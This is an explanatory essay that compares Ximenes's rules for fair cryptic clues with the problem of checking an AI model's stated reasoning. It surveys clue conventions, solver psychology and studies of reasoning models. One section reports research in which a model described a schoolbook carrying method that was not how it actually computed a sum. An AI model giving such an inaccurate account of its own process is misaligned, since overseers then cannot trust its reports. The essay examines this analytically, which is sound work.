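# Ximenean fairness as a standard for checkable reasoning in AI

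## Cryptic clues, and what it means for a model to explain itself

Ximenean fairness is a standard for writing clues in cryptic crosswords. The setter, or clue writer, may mislead the solver as long as the words of the clue, read the right way, lead to the answer. The name comes from Ximenes, the pseudonym of Derrick Somerset Macnutt, who wrote crosswords for *The Observer* from 1939 and set out his rules in *Ximenes On The Art Of The Crossword* (1966).

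The standard is also relevant to AI. AI systems now give reasons along with their answers, often pages of them, and someone has to decide whether the reasons hold up. That reader can see the reasons and the answer but not the process that produced them. A crossword solver is in a similar position, because the setter isn't there to explain what he meant. How far the similarity goes depends on details of both crosswords and AI.

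### How a cryptic clue works

An ordinary clue is only a definition. "Type of tree (3)" fits ASH, ELM, FIG, FIR, OAK and YEW, and the solver needs letters from crossing answers to tell which one the setter meant. A cryptic clue indicates its answer twice, by meaning and by spelling. The solver can answer "Type of tree has changed (3)" without crossing letters, because "changed" signals an anagram of "has" and ASH is the only tree those letters spell.

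A better example is "Chaperone shredded corset (6)". Its surface, the meaning it has as everyday English, is that a chaperone tore up a corset. This has nothing to do with the answer, ESCORT. The solver has to ignore the surface and split the clue in two. "Chaperone" is the definition, which gives the meaning of the answer, since to chaperone people is to escort them. "Shredded corset" is the wordplay, which gives instructions for spelling the answer. "Shredded" is the indicator, a word that names an operation. Here it indicates an anagram, because shredding something leaves its pieces out of order. "Corset" supplies the six letters to rearrange, and the number in brackets gives the length of the answer.

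Nothing in the clue is false, and no word is left over. The clue misleads through its grammar. On the surface, "shredded" is a verb with the chaperone as its subject. In the cryptic reading, it is an adjective describing "corset", with an unpunctuated break before it. A solver might reasonably put the break after "shredded" instead and take "corset" as the definition. Then "chaperone" would have to supply the letters, but it has nine and the answer has six. The solver can therefore rule out that reading without asking anyone.

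Anagrams are only one of the common operations. Prospect's *One hundred down* (2013), an article by a professional setter, includes the clue "Fish had to leave harbour (4)". The fish is a haddock, and removing "had" leaves DOCK. In "Region of the Far East (4)", the answer, AREA, is spelled out across the last two words. Solvers also have to learn some vocabulary, such as "flower" for something that flows, which may be a river. These conventions are public, so a beginner can look them up without knowing anything about the particular setter.

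### From Torquemada to Ximenes

The *Sunday Express* printed the first British crossword in November 1924. Every clue was a definition, as in the American puzzles it followed. Howland Jackson recounts in *Beastly Clues* (2022) that Edward Powys Mathers, a poet and translator, thought the American style too easy to hold anyone interested in words for long. Mathers took the name Torquemada, after the Spanish inquisitor, and set 670 puzzles for *The Observer* from March 1926 until his death in February 1939.

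Some of his clues could appear in a crossword today. "Product of a noise many associated with lobster" gives MAYONNAISE, an anagram of "a noise many". Others left out a step that the solver had to supply. The answer to "In shape nothing more than a poet" is OVOID, made by putting the letter O ("nothing") inside OVID (the poet). No word in the clue indicates that the O goes inside, so a solver might add it at either end, get OOVID or OVIDO, and have to guess where it belongs. Some clues had no wordplay at all. In one couplet, as many "merulae" as there are hours in a day find "living tombs in me". To get the answer, PIE, the solver has to know that merulae are blackbirds and remember the nursery rhyme in which twenty-four of them are baked in a pie.

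The difficulty of Torquemada's puzzles varied widely. According to Millington, in *Torquemada*, the paper received up to 7,000 correct solutions in a week, but at least twice only one solver succeeded. The whole Balliol common room once admitted defeat. Macnutt took two or three years to become a regular solver, and he did it by learning how Torquemada thought rather than by learning a set of rules. "Gradually one came to follow the workings of his mind," he wrote as Ximenes. Under the later standard, solvers would no longer need that skill.

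Ximenes's own account is kind to Torquemada, though what followed is sometimes told as a revolt against an unfair setter. He could hardly remember feeling cheated when he failed to solve a Torquemada puzzle, and he thought rules of clue-writing were for "ordinary mortals", not for a genius like Torquemada. He worried about other setters, including himself. When he and two colleagues took over the *Observer* puzzle in 1939, he began by copying Torquemada's manner, and in later life he winced at the results.

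Alistair Ferguson Ritchie, headmaster of Wells Cathedral School, set crosswords for the magazine *The Listener* under the name Afrit. His puzzles could be very hard, and some drew no correct entries. In 1949 he published *Armchair Crosswords*, a collection of forty easier puzzles with a three-page introduction. Some reference works date the book to 1946, but a reader's letter from 1954, reproduced on the Listener Crossword website, gives 1949. According to Crossword Centre's *Armchair Crosswords*, nobody before him had written down rules for clues. The introduction is better remembered than the puzzles because of one sentence, which Crossword Unclued's *Afrit's Armchair Crosswords* (2010) quotes: "You need not mean what you say, but you must say what you mean."

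The corset clue shows both halves of this. Its setter doesn't mean, and doesn't have to mean, that anybody tore a garment. The intended instruction is to rearrange the letters of CORSET, and "shredded corset" is a fair, if veiled, way to give it. Afrit added that solvers are at fault if they misread wording that can be taken two ways, but the setter is at fault if the wording can't logically be taken the right way.

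By later standards, Afrit's own clues were not always fair. One of them is "You won't get fat out of this, though the char-lady does (6)". The answer is CLEANS, which is what the char-lady does. The first part of the clue suggests LEAN, as the opposite of fat, but nothing in the clue indicates the C or the S.

Ximenes expanded the three pages into a book. His first aim was that a solver who has thought of the right answer should never be afraid to write it in, and he thought a setter could achieve this only by following Afrit's maxim. From 1945 he also spread his views through a competition in which solvers wrote their own clue for a given word, and he soon began to send out slips with his comments on the entries. By the 1960s a single competition could draw more than 700 entries, and about three-quarters of the competitors he heard from asked for the slips, so his rules reached many people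 who wrote clues as well as solving them.

Clues in general were moving the same way. By Ximenes's tallies, 10 of the 58 clues in the first *Times* crossword, of February 1930, were cryptic clues of the modern kind. In a *Times* puzzle from shortly before his book, 24 of the 32 were, although he would have objected to the wording of as many as 10 of those.

Wikipedia's article on cryptic crosswords describes a fair clue roughly as one that a solver can work out by deduction, without leaps of faith or insight into the setter's thought processes. This is a later summary of the standard, not Ximenes's own wording, and it is marked "citation needed". Setters use similar language, and *Setting Things Right*, a MyCrossword blog post about Ximenes's principles, also rules out "wild leaps of faith".

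Ximenes's own writing supports the substance, at least. He claimed that a solver could "deduce" a word without ever having met it, and he worked through a difficult example, AGRASTE, an obsolete form from the poet Edmund Spenser. His clue is "Tucked in, getting outside fat in Paris, becoming well-favoured as of ..." Here "getting outside" tells the solver to put one word around another. "Tucked in" is probably ATE, and "fat in Paris" is a French word for fat, either GRAS or GROS. If the French word went in after the T, the answer would begin ATG, which no English word does, so it goes in after the A. That leaves AGRASTE and AGROSTE. The definition points to AGRASTE, because "well-favoured" suggests "grace". The solver then needs a dictionary only to confirm the answer.

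The solver reasons more like a detective than a logician, eliminating candidates until one is left. "Probably ATE" is a guess that the later steps confirm. The psychologists Friedlander and Fine (2020), in *Fluid Intelligence is Key to Successful Cryptic Crossword Solving*, similarly call solving "code-cracking detection work", in which the solver separates the components of a clue and deduces the rules that govern them.

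### What a language model writes when it explains an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The calculation uses a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers don't set by hand. Instead, they run the formula over a vast quantity of text and repeatedly make small changes to the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Further training then rewards helpful and correct answers.

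A trained model works, but its developers cannot tell how just by inspecting it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that models learn their own strategies during training, that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, and that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

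Many models write some text, called a chain of thought, between the question and their final answer. For example, if asked what seven tickets cost at £12 each with £5 off the total, a model may first write that seven twelves are 84, then that 84 less 5 is 79, and then answer £79. This can improve the answer because each new word depends on all the words so far, so once the model has written "84", it can use that number in the next step. When the model uses the text this way, the chain of thought is part of how it works out the answer.

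But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model uses it that way. To produce the final "79", the model may draw on any of the written steps, the question, and what it learned in training. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell which it used.

In an ordinary program that keeps a log, the programmer places an instruction at each step to add a line to the log, so the log records what ran. A model's explanation has no such connection to the computation behind its answer. The model produces the explanation a word at a time, just as it produces everything else. Since its training text contains many explanations by people, its account of how it did a sum may well resemble a person's account of how to do one.

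*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a model whose explanation of its arithmetic didn't match how it got the answer. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

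The reply is a correct derivation of 95, and anyone can check each line, but it isn't how this model got 95. The example is small, and the model wrote the explanation after it had settled on the answer, so we can't tell from it how often a chain of thought written before the answer misdescribes how the model reached it. The example does show that the steps on the page can support an answer without being the steps that produced it.

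Crossword solvers don't need a clue for ESCORT to record how the word came to be in the grid. The setter who wrote the *Prospect* article always fills in the whole grid before he starts on the clues, then looks for wordplay to fit each answer. Someone who relies on a model may want more from its explanation, such as some assurance about how the model will handle the next sum. A model's stated derivation is the set of steps it gives in support of its answer, whether or not it used them. Can a reader check a stated derivation from the text alone, and if it passes, what has the reader learned?

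## The rules Ximenes laid down for a fair clue

Ximenes wanted solvers to be able to check an answer without asking the setter what he had meant, and in his 1966 book he worked out what a clue must contain to allow this. The fifth chapter, *Cluemanship*, starts from Afrit's maxim that a setter must say what he means but need not mean what he says. Ximenes admits to reversing the maxim himself when he doesn't think, so he explains it with a clue, "Rending granite all to pieces".

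On the surface, the clue describes a very strong man smashing rock, but the setter means that the answer is a word for "rending" formed by rearranging the letters of "granite", which gives TEARING. The words can bear that meaning because to rend is to tear, and a thing that is "all to pieces" has its parts out of order. GRANITE has other anagrams, but none of them means "rending", so once a solver has thought of TEARING, in Ximenes's phrase, "humanly speaking it must be right".

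A fair clue can still be very hard. In *Beginnings*, the first chapter, Ximenes describes a competition that the *Daily News* ran in 1925, with a first prize of £5,000. The paper had the novelist Gilbert Frankau eliminate competitors with harder and harder puzzles. One puzzle required French, Spanish, German, Italian and higher mathematics, and more than 300 people got through it. Nobody completely solved the last puzzle, which had "A make" and "A chorus" as complete clues. Ximenes concluded that the best solvers are so persistent that a setter can reduce them to one winner only by being unfair.

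### The definition

With few exceptions, Ximenes required a clue to refer either to two meanings of the answer or to one meaning and the answer's letters. He thought the solver had a right to more guidance than a single definition gives. For example, "Close (6)" is a true description of CLENCH, since to clench a fist is to close it. But when he looked up "close" in a dictionary of synonyms, he found eight other six-letter words, including FINISH, HIDDEN and STINGY, and not CLENCH. His own clue was "Close, two short chapters about former Yorkshire captain". C and CH, both abbreviations for "chapter", go around LEN, for the cricketer Sir Leonard Hutton.

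Other setters left out the definition instead. "Son lent caption (anag.)" leads to CONSTANTINOPLE, and hardly anyone who found that answer would doubt it. Ximenes conceded that such a clue guides the solver, but he called its setters mean, inartistic and even lazy. He thought them mean because they withheld what anyone guessing a word naturally wants to know, which is who or what it is. The solver can still check the answer, so his complaint here is about what a setter owes the solver.

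The definition must also match the answer's part of speech. One of his bad examples is "Can the station be altered? He sticks his toes in (9)". The answer is OBSTINATE, an anagram of "station be". Someone who sticks his toes in is obstinate, but "he" should lead to a noun, and OBSTINATE is an adjective. A careful solver who worked out the anagram would have a reason to reject the right answer. "Put the swot in the river: that will burst him" has a similar fault. PLOD goes inside EXE, a river in Devon, to make EXPLODE, but "that will burst him" doesn't define a verb meaning "burst".

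An example isn't a definition. Ximenes pointed out that "tuber" defines "potato", whereas a potato is only one example of a tuber. One of his clues for PROTUBERANT was "Sticking out for the potato insect?", in which "for the potato insect" gives PRO, TUBER and ANT. The question mark signals that "potato" is only an example.

### The wordplay

Every operation on the letters needs an indicator. "The orchestra pulls a heavy weight" leads to CARTHORSE, an anagram of "orchestra", but no word in the clue indicates the rearrangement. Ximenes preferred "Clumsy great creature puts the orchestra out of tune". He found the same omission in an early *Times* puzzle, where "Caning me — and how the schoolmaster looks when he is" gave MENACING. He would have been satisfied if the clue had included the word "roughly".

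Some setters defended leaving out the indicator by arguing that the number of letters is enough of a hint. But Ximenes noticed that without an indicator, a solver starts to suspect every word or phrase that is as long as the answer.

The indicator also has to describe the right operation. "Return" suits a word that runs backwards across the grid, but in a down answer the letters go up, so Ximenes wanted the clue to describe the word as rising. He was just as strict about parts of words. ND is the heart of LONDON, but IVE isn't the centre of UNIVERSE, because it lies slightly to one side. He objected to "There's a horse in the stable with a lion's tail" for STALLION. The clue joins STALL (the stable) to ION (the lion's tail), but ION is three of the four letters in LION, which is too much of the word to be its tail.

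Setters still make worse mistakes than that. In Free Crosswords Online's *More thoughts on Ximenean clueing*, the setter Alberich objects to "Fashionable attempt inside goal (6)" for TRENDY. "Attempt" is TRY and "goal" is END, so a solver who followed the instruction would put TRY inside END and get something like ENTRYD. TRENDY has END inside TRY. The instruction is wrong, even though anyone who thinks of TRENDY can see what the setter meant and may be tempted to let it go.

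No word may do two jobs at once. "Can the station be altered?" also breaks this rule. To tell the solver to alter the letters of "station be", the setter would need a second "be": "Can the station be be altered?" Nobody would print that, so he uses one "be" both as letters and as part of the instruction. Ximenes's best repair was "Station be altered? I'm determined not to budge". The first half is now an indignant question, and the second half defines the answer in the first person.

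"Hat could be dry (5)" is a simpler case. The answer is DERBY, an anagram of "be dry". If "could be" is the indicator, the solver has only DRY to rearrange, which is two letters short. If "be dry" supplies the letters, only "could" is left, and "could" doesn't indicate an anagram.

Ximenes disagreed with Afrit about indirect anagrams, in which the setter doesn't print the letters that the solver has to rearrange. "Tough form of monster" leads to HARDY, an anagram of HYDRA, but the solver has to think of HYDRA from "monster" alone, and Ximenes asked why it shouldn't be GIANT. He had sometimes used the device himself, and Crossword Unclued found examples in Afrit's *Armchair Crosswords*. Ximenes came to believe that wordplay is there to help the solver and that an indirect anagram hardly ever does, unless the missing word has virtually no alternatives. Otherwise, the solver sees how the clue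 works only after getting the answer by other means.

An indirect anagram may be accurate. A hydra is a monster, "form of" is a reasonable anagram indicator, and HARDY, an anagram of HYDRA, means tough. Someone who already has the answer can check every part of the clue, but Ximenes also wanted the solver to be able to use the wordplay before knowing the answer.

Ximenes didn't object to every unstated word, though. In "Heater with electric valve reflex — one just out", he expected the solver to think of ETNA, a kind of heater, and TUBED, for "with electric valve", then reverse the two together to get DEBUTANTE. The difference seems to be that the HARDY clue leaves more to guess. ETNATUBED has only one reversal, while the letters of HYDRA have 120 possible orders, and the solver can't be sure that the monster is HYDRA.

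The setter Fez, in a MyCrossword post from February 2026, draws the line in much the same place. Fez accepts "most of wages" for INCOM, part of NINCOMPOOP, because the solver only has to think of INCOME and drop a letter. An earlier MyCrossword post rejects "Strange clues apart (5)", in which the solver has to turn "clues" into IDEAS and then rearrange it to get ASIDE. It also rejects "Yours truly entertained by tape deck (6)", where SETTER is hidden in "cassette recorder", a phrase that doesn't appear in the clue. Fez leaves the cases in between to the judgement of setters and puzzle testers.

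### "Nothing else"

Azed, whose real name is Jonathan Crowther, took over the *Observer* puzzle after Ximenes died in 1971. He summarized a good cryptic clue as containing a precise definition, a fair subsidiary indication (the wordplay) and nothing else. Sibyl cites this summary in *Composing cryptic crosswords*, a guide for the American National Puzzlers' League, when advising setters to avoid unnecessary words.

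Azed's "nothing else" is a little stricter than what Ximenes wrote. Ximenes discussed the clue "This girl appears in black at every party she goes to (4)". The answer, KATE, runs from the end of "black" to the start of "every", and the last four words serve only the surface reading. He hated those words and called them "eyewash", but he allowed that the clue might be fair and objected to it as inartistic. He much preferred Afrit's "Girl detected in imitating Lady Sneerwell (6)", where the answer, GLADYS, uses letters from all three of the last words.

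A spare word does more harm when it suggests a wrong reading. Alberich gives the example "Animal returns to grass (4)" in Free Crosswords Online's *What is Ximenean clueing all about?* DEER written backwards is REED, a grass, and "to" only joins the two halves. But "to grass" also means to inform on someone, so a solver could reasonably look for a verb with that meaning. Alberich minds the "to" less in "Saturnalia upsetting to national (10)", which gives AUSTRALIAN, because English has no verb "to national".

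### What Ximenes let pass

A careful writer would put a colon or a dash after "Rending" in the granite clue, to separate the definition from the wordplay. Ximenes let setters leave it out, because writers ordinarily punctuate to make their meaning plain and a setter is trying to veil his. He admitted that his position was weak, since he had declared his devotion to Afrit's principles and believed that Afrit would have insisted on the punctuation. But a setter who omits a colon has still said what he means, "though perhaps in telegraphese", which isn't true of one who adds a false comma to improve the surface.

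Ximenes allowed a setter, at a pinch, to add an unnecessary capital letter, but never to remove a necessary one. He expected readers to find this illogical, but denied that it was. People do sometimes capitalise ordinary nouns, so a setter can claim to be doing the same, but a name without its capital is just a mistake. Even so, he couldn't bring himself to capitalise a verb in the middle of a sentence. In the CLENCH clue, he wanted "Close" to look like the name of another Yorkshire cricketer, so he put it first, where it would have a capital anyway.

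In both cases he asked whether people ever write that way. The rules depend on much shared knowledge of this kind. The solver of the CLENCH clue has to know that a clue has two parts, that "about" can mean that some letters go around others, and that C and CH are short for "chapter". For one clue to ANGEL, Ximenes relied on the name of an old English coin, which he reckoned solvers could confirm with a glance at the dictionary. He was stricter about everyday puzzles, which he thought people should be able to solve without books.

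A clue can rely on well-known material and still be unfair. Ximenes invented "Loan no public speaker wanted (4)" to resemble a real clue he didn't dare quote. The answer is EARS. In *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony asks the crowd to lend him their ears, and later tells them he is no orator. Ximenes deliberately chose one of the best-known speeches in English, and he still thought clues of this type outrageously unfair without further help.

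The setters of *The Nation*, an American magazine, once made a similar mistake. They recount in The Nation's *Fair and Square* that they clued PETULANCE as "Sulky quality encountered downtown? (9)", hoping that solvers would think of Petula Clark, who sang "Downtown". Most people felt that the clue didn't work, and the setters came to agree that it wasn't fair. A solver can look up who sang "Downtown", but can't tell from the clue that the setters had a singer in mind.

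Conventions can also outlast the knowledge they depend on. Setters have long used "West" to indicate MAE, after the film star Mae West. Alberich, on Free Crosswords Online, would like to retire the convention, doubting that many people under forty know who she was.

### The libertarian objection

Setters known as libertarians think convention can excuse some bad grammar, since solvers already rely on so many conventions. Their hero is John Graham, a Church of England minister who set puzzles for *The Guardian* as Araucaria until he died in 2013, aged 92. He never drew up a rival set of rules, but The Nation's *Monkey Puzzle Tree* quotes a test he proposed: "Any clue is legitimate which leads, by whatever route, to an answer" that the solver can, 80 per cent of the time, know to be correct as soon as it comes to mind.

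This is close to Ximenes's first aim, that a solver should never be afraid to write in the right answer. But Araucaria didn't mind how the solver reached the answer and could accept some doubt.

Araucaria once explained the difference with a clue for CAIN, which his *Guardian* editor later recalled: "Having committed a murder, I am in prison." The letter I goes inside CAN, a slang word for prison. A strict Ximenean objects that CAIN is a noun and "having committed a murder" isn't, and that "I" is a letter, so the verb should be "is". The editor's strict version, as The Nation reports it, is "Being guilty of murder, I must be put in prison." Here "being" can be a noun, which makes Cain a being guilty of murder, and "must be" suits a letter as well as a person. Araucaria thought *Guardian* solvers would find his own version fair, and better, and the editor wrote that most of them agreed with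 him.

Wit is the usual defence of such liberties. Astle (2011), in *Ximenes vs Araucaria*, writes as a libertarian setter willing to "cut the odd corner in hope of delight". Astle's examples include Araucaria's clue for HISPANIC, "Latino in fear of Latino?", where a Latino's fear is HIS PANIC. A Ximenean would complain that the clue doesn't properly indicate that anything should be put together, but a solver who sees the joke is unlikely to doubt the answer.

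Libertarians can also argue that familiarity makes a device fair. "Man changing line around Gateshead (5)" gives NIGEL, an anagram of "line" around G, the "head" of "gate". Strictly, "Gateshead" doesn't mean the head of "gate", any more than "redhead" means the top of "red", which was Ximenes's example of the fault. On Free Crosswords Online, Alberich agrees about the grammar and no longer writes such clues, but doesn't complain when others do, because the trick is now so well known that a solver can hardly feel cheated.

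Ximenes considered the clue "I am in the plot, that's clear", where putting I inside PLAN gives PLAIN. Setters could defend "I am" by saying that everyone knows the convention and that it deceives nobody. He replied that "a common convention involving inaccuracy is a bad one". The setter could also easily be accurate by writing "I must be" or "I can be" instead. Ximenes had allowed missing punctuation because that inaccuracy was smaller and insisting on the colon would have spoiled the surface reading.

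The reply is more convincing against some conventions than others. If setters may leave out anagram indicators, every solver has more work to do, because any phrase of the right length might be an anagram. "I am" causes no such trouble, because an experienced solver will try the letter I whichever verb follows it. The stricter wording does give beginners a small but real advantage, since "I must be in the plot" makes sense in ordinary English with "I" as a letter, while someone has to explain "I am" to them.

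Libertarians don't accept everything either. In "Walter now is to change (5)", the setter wanted solvers to read "now" as "no W" and remove the W from WALTER to get ALTER. Alberich, on Free Crosswords Online, thinks almost every setter would say this goes too far. A more famous example is "HIJKLMNO (5)". The letters run from H to O, which sounds like H2O, so the answer is WATER. Alberich calls it both brilliant and unfair, and doubts that anyone would dare to use it again. He calls the worst of these "yeah, right" clues, where the solver guesses the answer, works out the explanation afterwards and isn't satisfied by it. Ximenes had much the same complaint about HARDY.

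Too much strictness can also spoil a clue. A clue for CARPET might use Rover, which is also a typical name for a dog, as an example of a car, a dog as an example of a pet, and Axminster as an example of a carpet. A setter who flagged each example separately might write "Rover, perhaps, maybe a dog in Axminster possibly (6)". Alberich prefers "Could be Rover, a dog in Axminster? (6)", even though a purist might dispute whether "could be" covers both the car and the dog. Ximenes himself granted that much could be said for the view that his principles would make crosswords too stereotyped. If every clue everywhere followed them, he wrote, the result might well be monotonous.

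Sixty years on, the two sides agree about most things. Astle thinks they share more than they dispute, and that they differ mainly over loose definitions, such as "found in hot water" for TEABAG, and shortcuts like "oxtail" for X. Fez, on MyCrossword, thinks people differ only in how much whimsy they will accept, and has no patience with setters who call themselves libertarians to excuse ungrammatical wordplay. Fez still counts "I am" as ungrammatical, and in the site's February post marks "I am in jail with a murderer (4)", another clue for CAIN, as plainly wrong.

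Astle reports one reason for the split, given by Dean Mayer, who sets crosswords for *The Times*. The paper doesn't name its setters, so they all follow a house style that leaves little room for experiment. *The Guardian* does name them. Its regular solvers know what to expect from Araucaria, and a liberty that would baffle them in an unsigned puzzle may seem fair in one of his. But they are then relying on their knowledge of his habits, as Macnutt did when he was learning to solve Torquemada.

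## Solving by deduction, solving by insight and confirming an answer

Araucaria didn't mind how solvers reached an answer, as long as they could tell it was right. Ximenes was far stricter about clues, but he too wrote mostly about what happens once the solver has an answer in mind.

A solver can derive an answer from the clue step by step. An answer can also come to mind suddenly, without any steps the solver could describe, which psychologists call insight. Either way, the solver can then confirm the answer by checking that it fits every part of the clue.

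Most of Ximenes's complaints about unfair clues are about confirming an answer. He imagines a solver who sees the published solution and says, "I thought of that but I rejected it as impossible". This solver had found the answer, but the clue gave no good reason to trust it. He made the same complaint about "Coastal noises", an early *Times* clue for SOUNDS. A sound is a narrow stretch of water between coasts, but Ximenes doubted that this made it coastal, so he would have hesitated to write the answer in. He preferred "Watery noises". He also disliked clues that are a quotation with a word missing. In a line of Shelley's that ends "I die! I faint! I ——!", a solver who has only the A and the L from crossing answers can't choose between FAIL and FALL.

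The indirect anagram for HARDY was an exception, since his complaint there was about finding the answer. But he promised less about finding an answer than about confirming one. He assures a solver who "has thought of" TEARING that it must be right, and doesn't say how to think of it.

### Finding TEARING and checking it

GRANITE has seven different letters, which can go in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders. Trying them all at one a second would take 84 minutes. Merriam-Webster's *Word Finder* lists only five of them as words: GRANITE itself, GRATINE (a cookery term), INGRATE, TANGIER and TEARING. Only TEARING means "rending". Checking that answer takes a few seconds, because the solver only has to cross off seven letters and ask whether "tear" means "rend".

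The difference is much larger for long words. CONSTANTINOPLE has fourteen letters, including three Ns, two Ts and two Os, so the number of distinct orders is 14! ÷ (3! × 2! × 2!), or about 3.6 billion. Trying them all at one a second would take about 115 years, while checking the answer still only means crossing off fourteen letters.

Nobody solves anagrams this way. A solver might notice that "rending" ends in ING and that GRANITE contains those three letters. If the answer also ends in ING, the other four letters can go in only 24 orders. Three of those are the familiar words RATE, TARE and TEAR, and only TEAR keeps its E when ING is added. The solver has derived TEARING in three or four steps, helped partly by the rule that a definition must match the answer's part of speech. The solver guessed the ending, though, because a word for "rending" doesn't have to end in ING.

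So "solvable by deduction" can mean that a patient person with a dictionary could reach the answer without inspiration, but not that solvers actually do this or that the answer follows from the clue as a theorem follows from axioms. The solver still has to recognise that "all to pieces" is an instruction and that it applies to "granite". Whether "tearing" and "rending" mean the same thing is a judgement about English, and a bigger dictionary might contain another anagram. Ximenes was right to say only that the answer was certain "humanly speaking".

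Many clues don't even give the solver a list to work through. In the CLENCH clue, a solver who doesn't think of Len Hutton has no letters to rearrange. Ximenes knew that many solvers relied on anagrams to get started, because in an anagram "the letters are there". Yet he recommended only three or four full anagrams in a puzzle of twenty-eight words, so most of his clues would have given solvers less to work with.

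### How solvers find answers

Friedlander and Fine (2016), in *The Grounded Expertise Components Approach*, say that a solver can either guess an answer from vocabulary and general knowledge, perhaps with the help of crossing letters, or work it out from the parts of the clue. They aimed an 84-question survey at expert solvers in 2007 and 2008 and at everyday solvers in 2010. They received 935 responses and kept 805 after removing incomplete, duplicate and joke entries. About half of these came from experts, most of whom could routinely finish a quality newspaper's cryptic within half an hour or regularly succeeded at harder puzzles. Because they recruited mainly through crossword websites and competitions, the sample consists of keen solvers.

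Friedlander and Fine (2018) reported the answers about insight two years later, in *The Penny Drops*. Solvers call the moment of insight the "penny-dropping moment", and Ximenes wrote that a setter veils the meaning so that "an enjoyable penny may drop". When solvers rated 26 statements about why they do cryptics, enjoying this moment came top with an average of 3.96 out of 5, just ahead of the unique satisfaction of cryptics at 3.94. Only 1.4% said they had never experienced it. About 80% had solved clues while doing something else, and about 80% said the answer was often obvious when they came back to a crossword after a break.

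These solvers reported their own habits, so the survey can't measure what share of answers comes by insight. But it shows that insight is an ordinary part of solving cryptics, even though the clues are meant to be solvable by deduction.

People can also reach the same kind of answer in different ways. Friedlander and Fine cite trials with highly skilled anagram solvers, who said 47% of their solutions came to mind at once, with no awareness of having done anything to get them. Another 27% came suddenly after failed attempts, and the solvers found the remaining 26% by testing likely combinations of letters.

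Psychologists recognise insight by its suddenness, a strong and usually pleasant emotion, and the ease with which everything falls into place afterwards. The fourth mark is a feeling of certainty, which insight usually brings, but people can feel certain and be wrong. A fair clue gives solvers a better check because its wording confirms the answer. "Frightened to death? (6,5)" may suggest SCARED STIFF immediately, and the solver might notice only afterwards that a "stiff" is a corpse, which explains "to death" and confirms the answer.

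Some solvers deliberately guess the answer before working out the wordplay. Games World of Puzzles (2022) advises anyone stuck on a long clue to guess from the definition and then "reverse engineer the wordplay" to see if it fits. Someone who follows this advice uses the wordplay only to check the answer.

Misdirection can make an answer harder to find without making it harder to confirm. According to Friedlander and Fine, an anagram is harder to solve if the printed letters already form a word, so HEART is harder to rearrange than THREA. GRANITE is hard to rearrange for the same reason, and the picture of a strong man smashing rock adds to the difficulty. But once the solver has thought of TEARING, neither makes the letters any harder to check. So Ximenes could let setters mislead solvers as much as they liked and still insist on fairness.

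Expert solvers seem to be better at ignoring a clue's surface meaning. Friedlander and Fine asked whether people noticed that meaning first or read the clue as code. In the top group, which included professional setters and championship finalists, 36% read clues mainly as code, compared with 17% of ordinary solvers. Yet the top group enjoyed the penny-dropping moment just as much. If insight means escaping a false reading, it isn't clear what these solvers are escaping, and Friedlander and Fine leave the question open.

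Friedlander and Fine also gave 28 solvers 45 minutes to complete a specially commissioned crossword of 27 clues. Together, the solvers got 90% of the clues right. Nineteen people finished, including 17 of the 18 experts but only 2 of the 10 others, in a median time of just over 22 minutes. The 19 finishers filled in the same grid, but a first look at recordings of the solvers thinking aloud suggested that the solvers didn't all reach their answers in the same way.

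### When a model changes its approach

A chain of thought sometimes contains what looks like insight. The model follows one line of reasoning, writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", and tries another. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) studied whether these changes of approach lead to better answers.

The researchers trained small models on cryptic clues, maths problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. The models had between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and the researchers gave the cryptic clues only to the smallest. They collected more than a million chains of thought at different stages of training and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which contained a change of approach.

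About 6.3% did. The smallest model was right 2.6% of the time when it changed its approach and 16.4% when it didn't. That comparison makes changing look worse than it was, because more than four-fifths of the changes came in Rush Hour, where this model was almost never right either way. On maths alone, it was right 14% of the time after a change and 33% otherwise. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro allowed for the problem and the randomness they had set in the model's word choice, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. Much of the gap probably arose because the model changed its approach more often on problems it found hard.

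On cryptic clues, by contrast, the model did better when it changed its approach. It attempted each of 130 artificially generated clues 640 times and changed its approach in only 1.2% of attempts. It was right in 20% of those and 10% of the rest, but after the same adjustments the advantage fell to about 3 points, which could easily have been chance. The model was also a very poor solver, getting 10 of the 130 clues right before training and 13 after it, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how a good solver works.

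The instructions for the crossword clues were in keeping with Ximenes's standards. They told the model to mark the definition, account for every letter, and not assume an anagram without a clear indicator. If a check failed, the model was to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" and explain what had gone wrong before trying again. One worked example, for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)", tries a hidden word, rejects it, and then joins IN ("at home") to SOLE (the fish) to make INSOLE. So when the model changed its approach, it was at least partly because the instructions had prompted it to.

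In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran every problem a second time with an added request to reconsider. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 32% to 41% on maths, but only from 9.7% to 10.2% on the crossword clues. Many individual crossword answers still changed. The model went from wrong to right 5,380 times and from right to wrong 5,004 times, losing about 60% of its original right answers. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because it wrote a new response each time. Still, a solver who could reliably confirm an answer would have kept most of the right ones.

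These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Of the two larger models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested on the maths problems, GPT-4o was less accurate when it changed its approach, and DeepSeek-R1 changed too rarely for a reliable comparison. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on more recent models. It tested eleven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles. In a rebus, pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase, as "poPPd" stands for "two peas in a pod".

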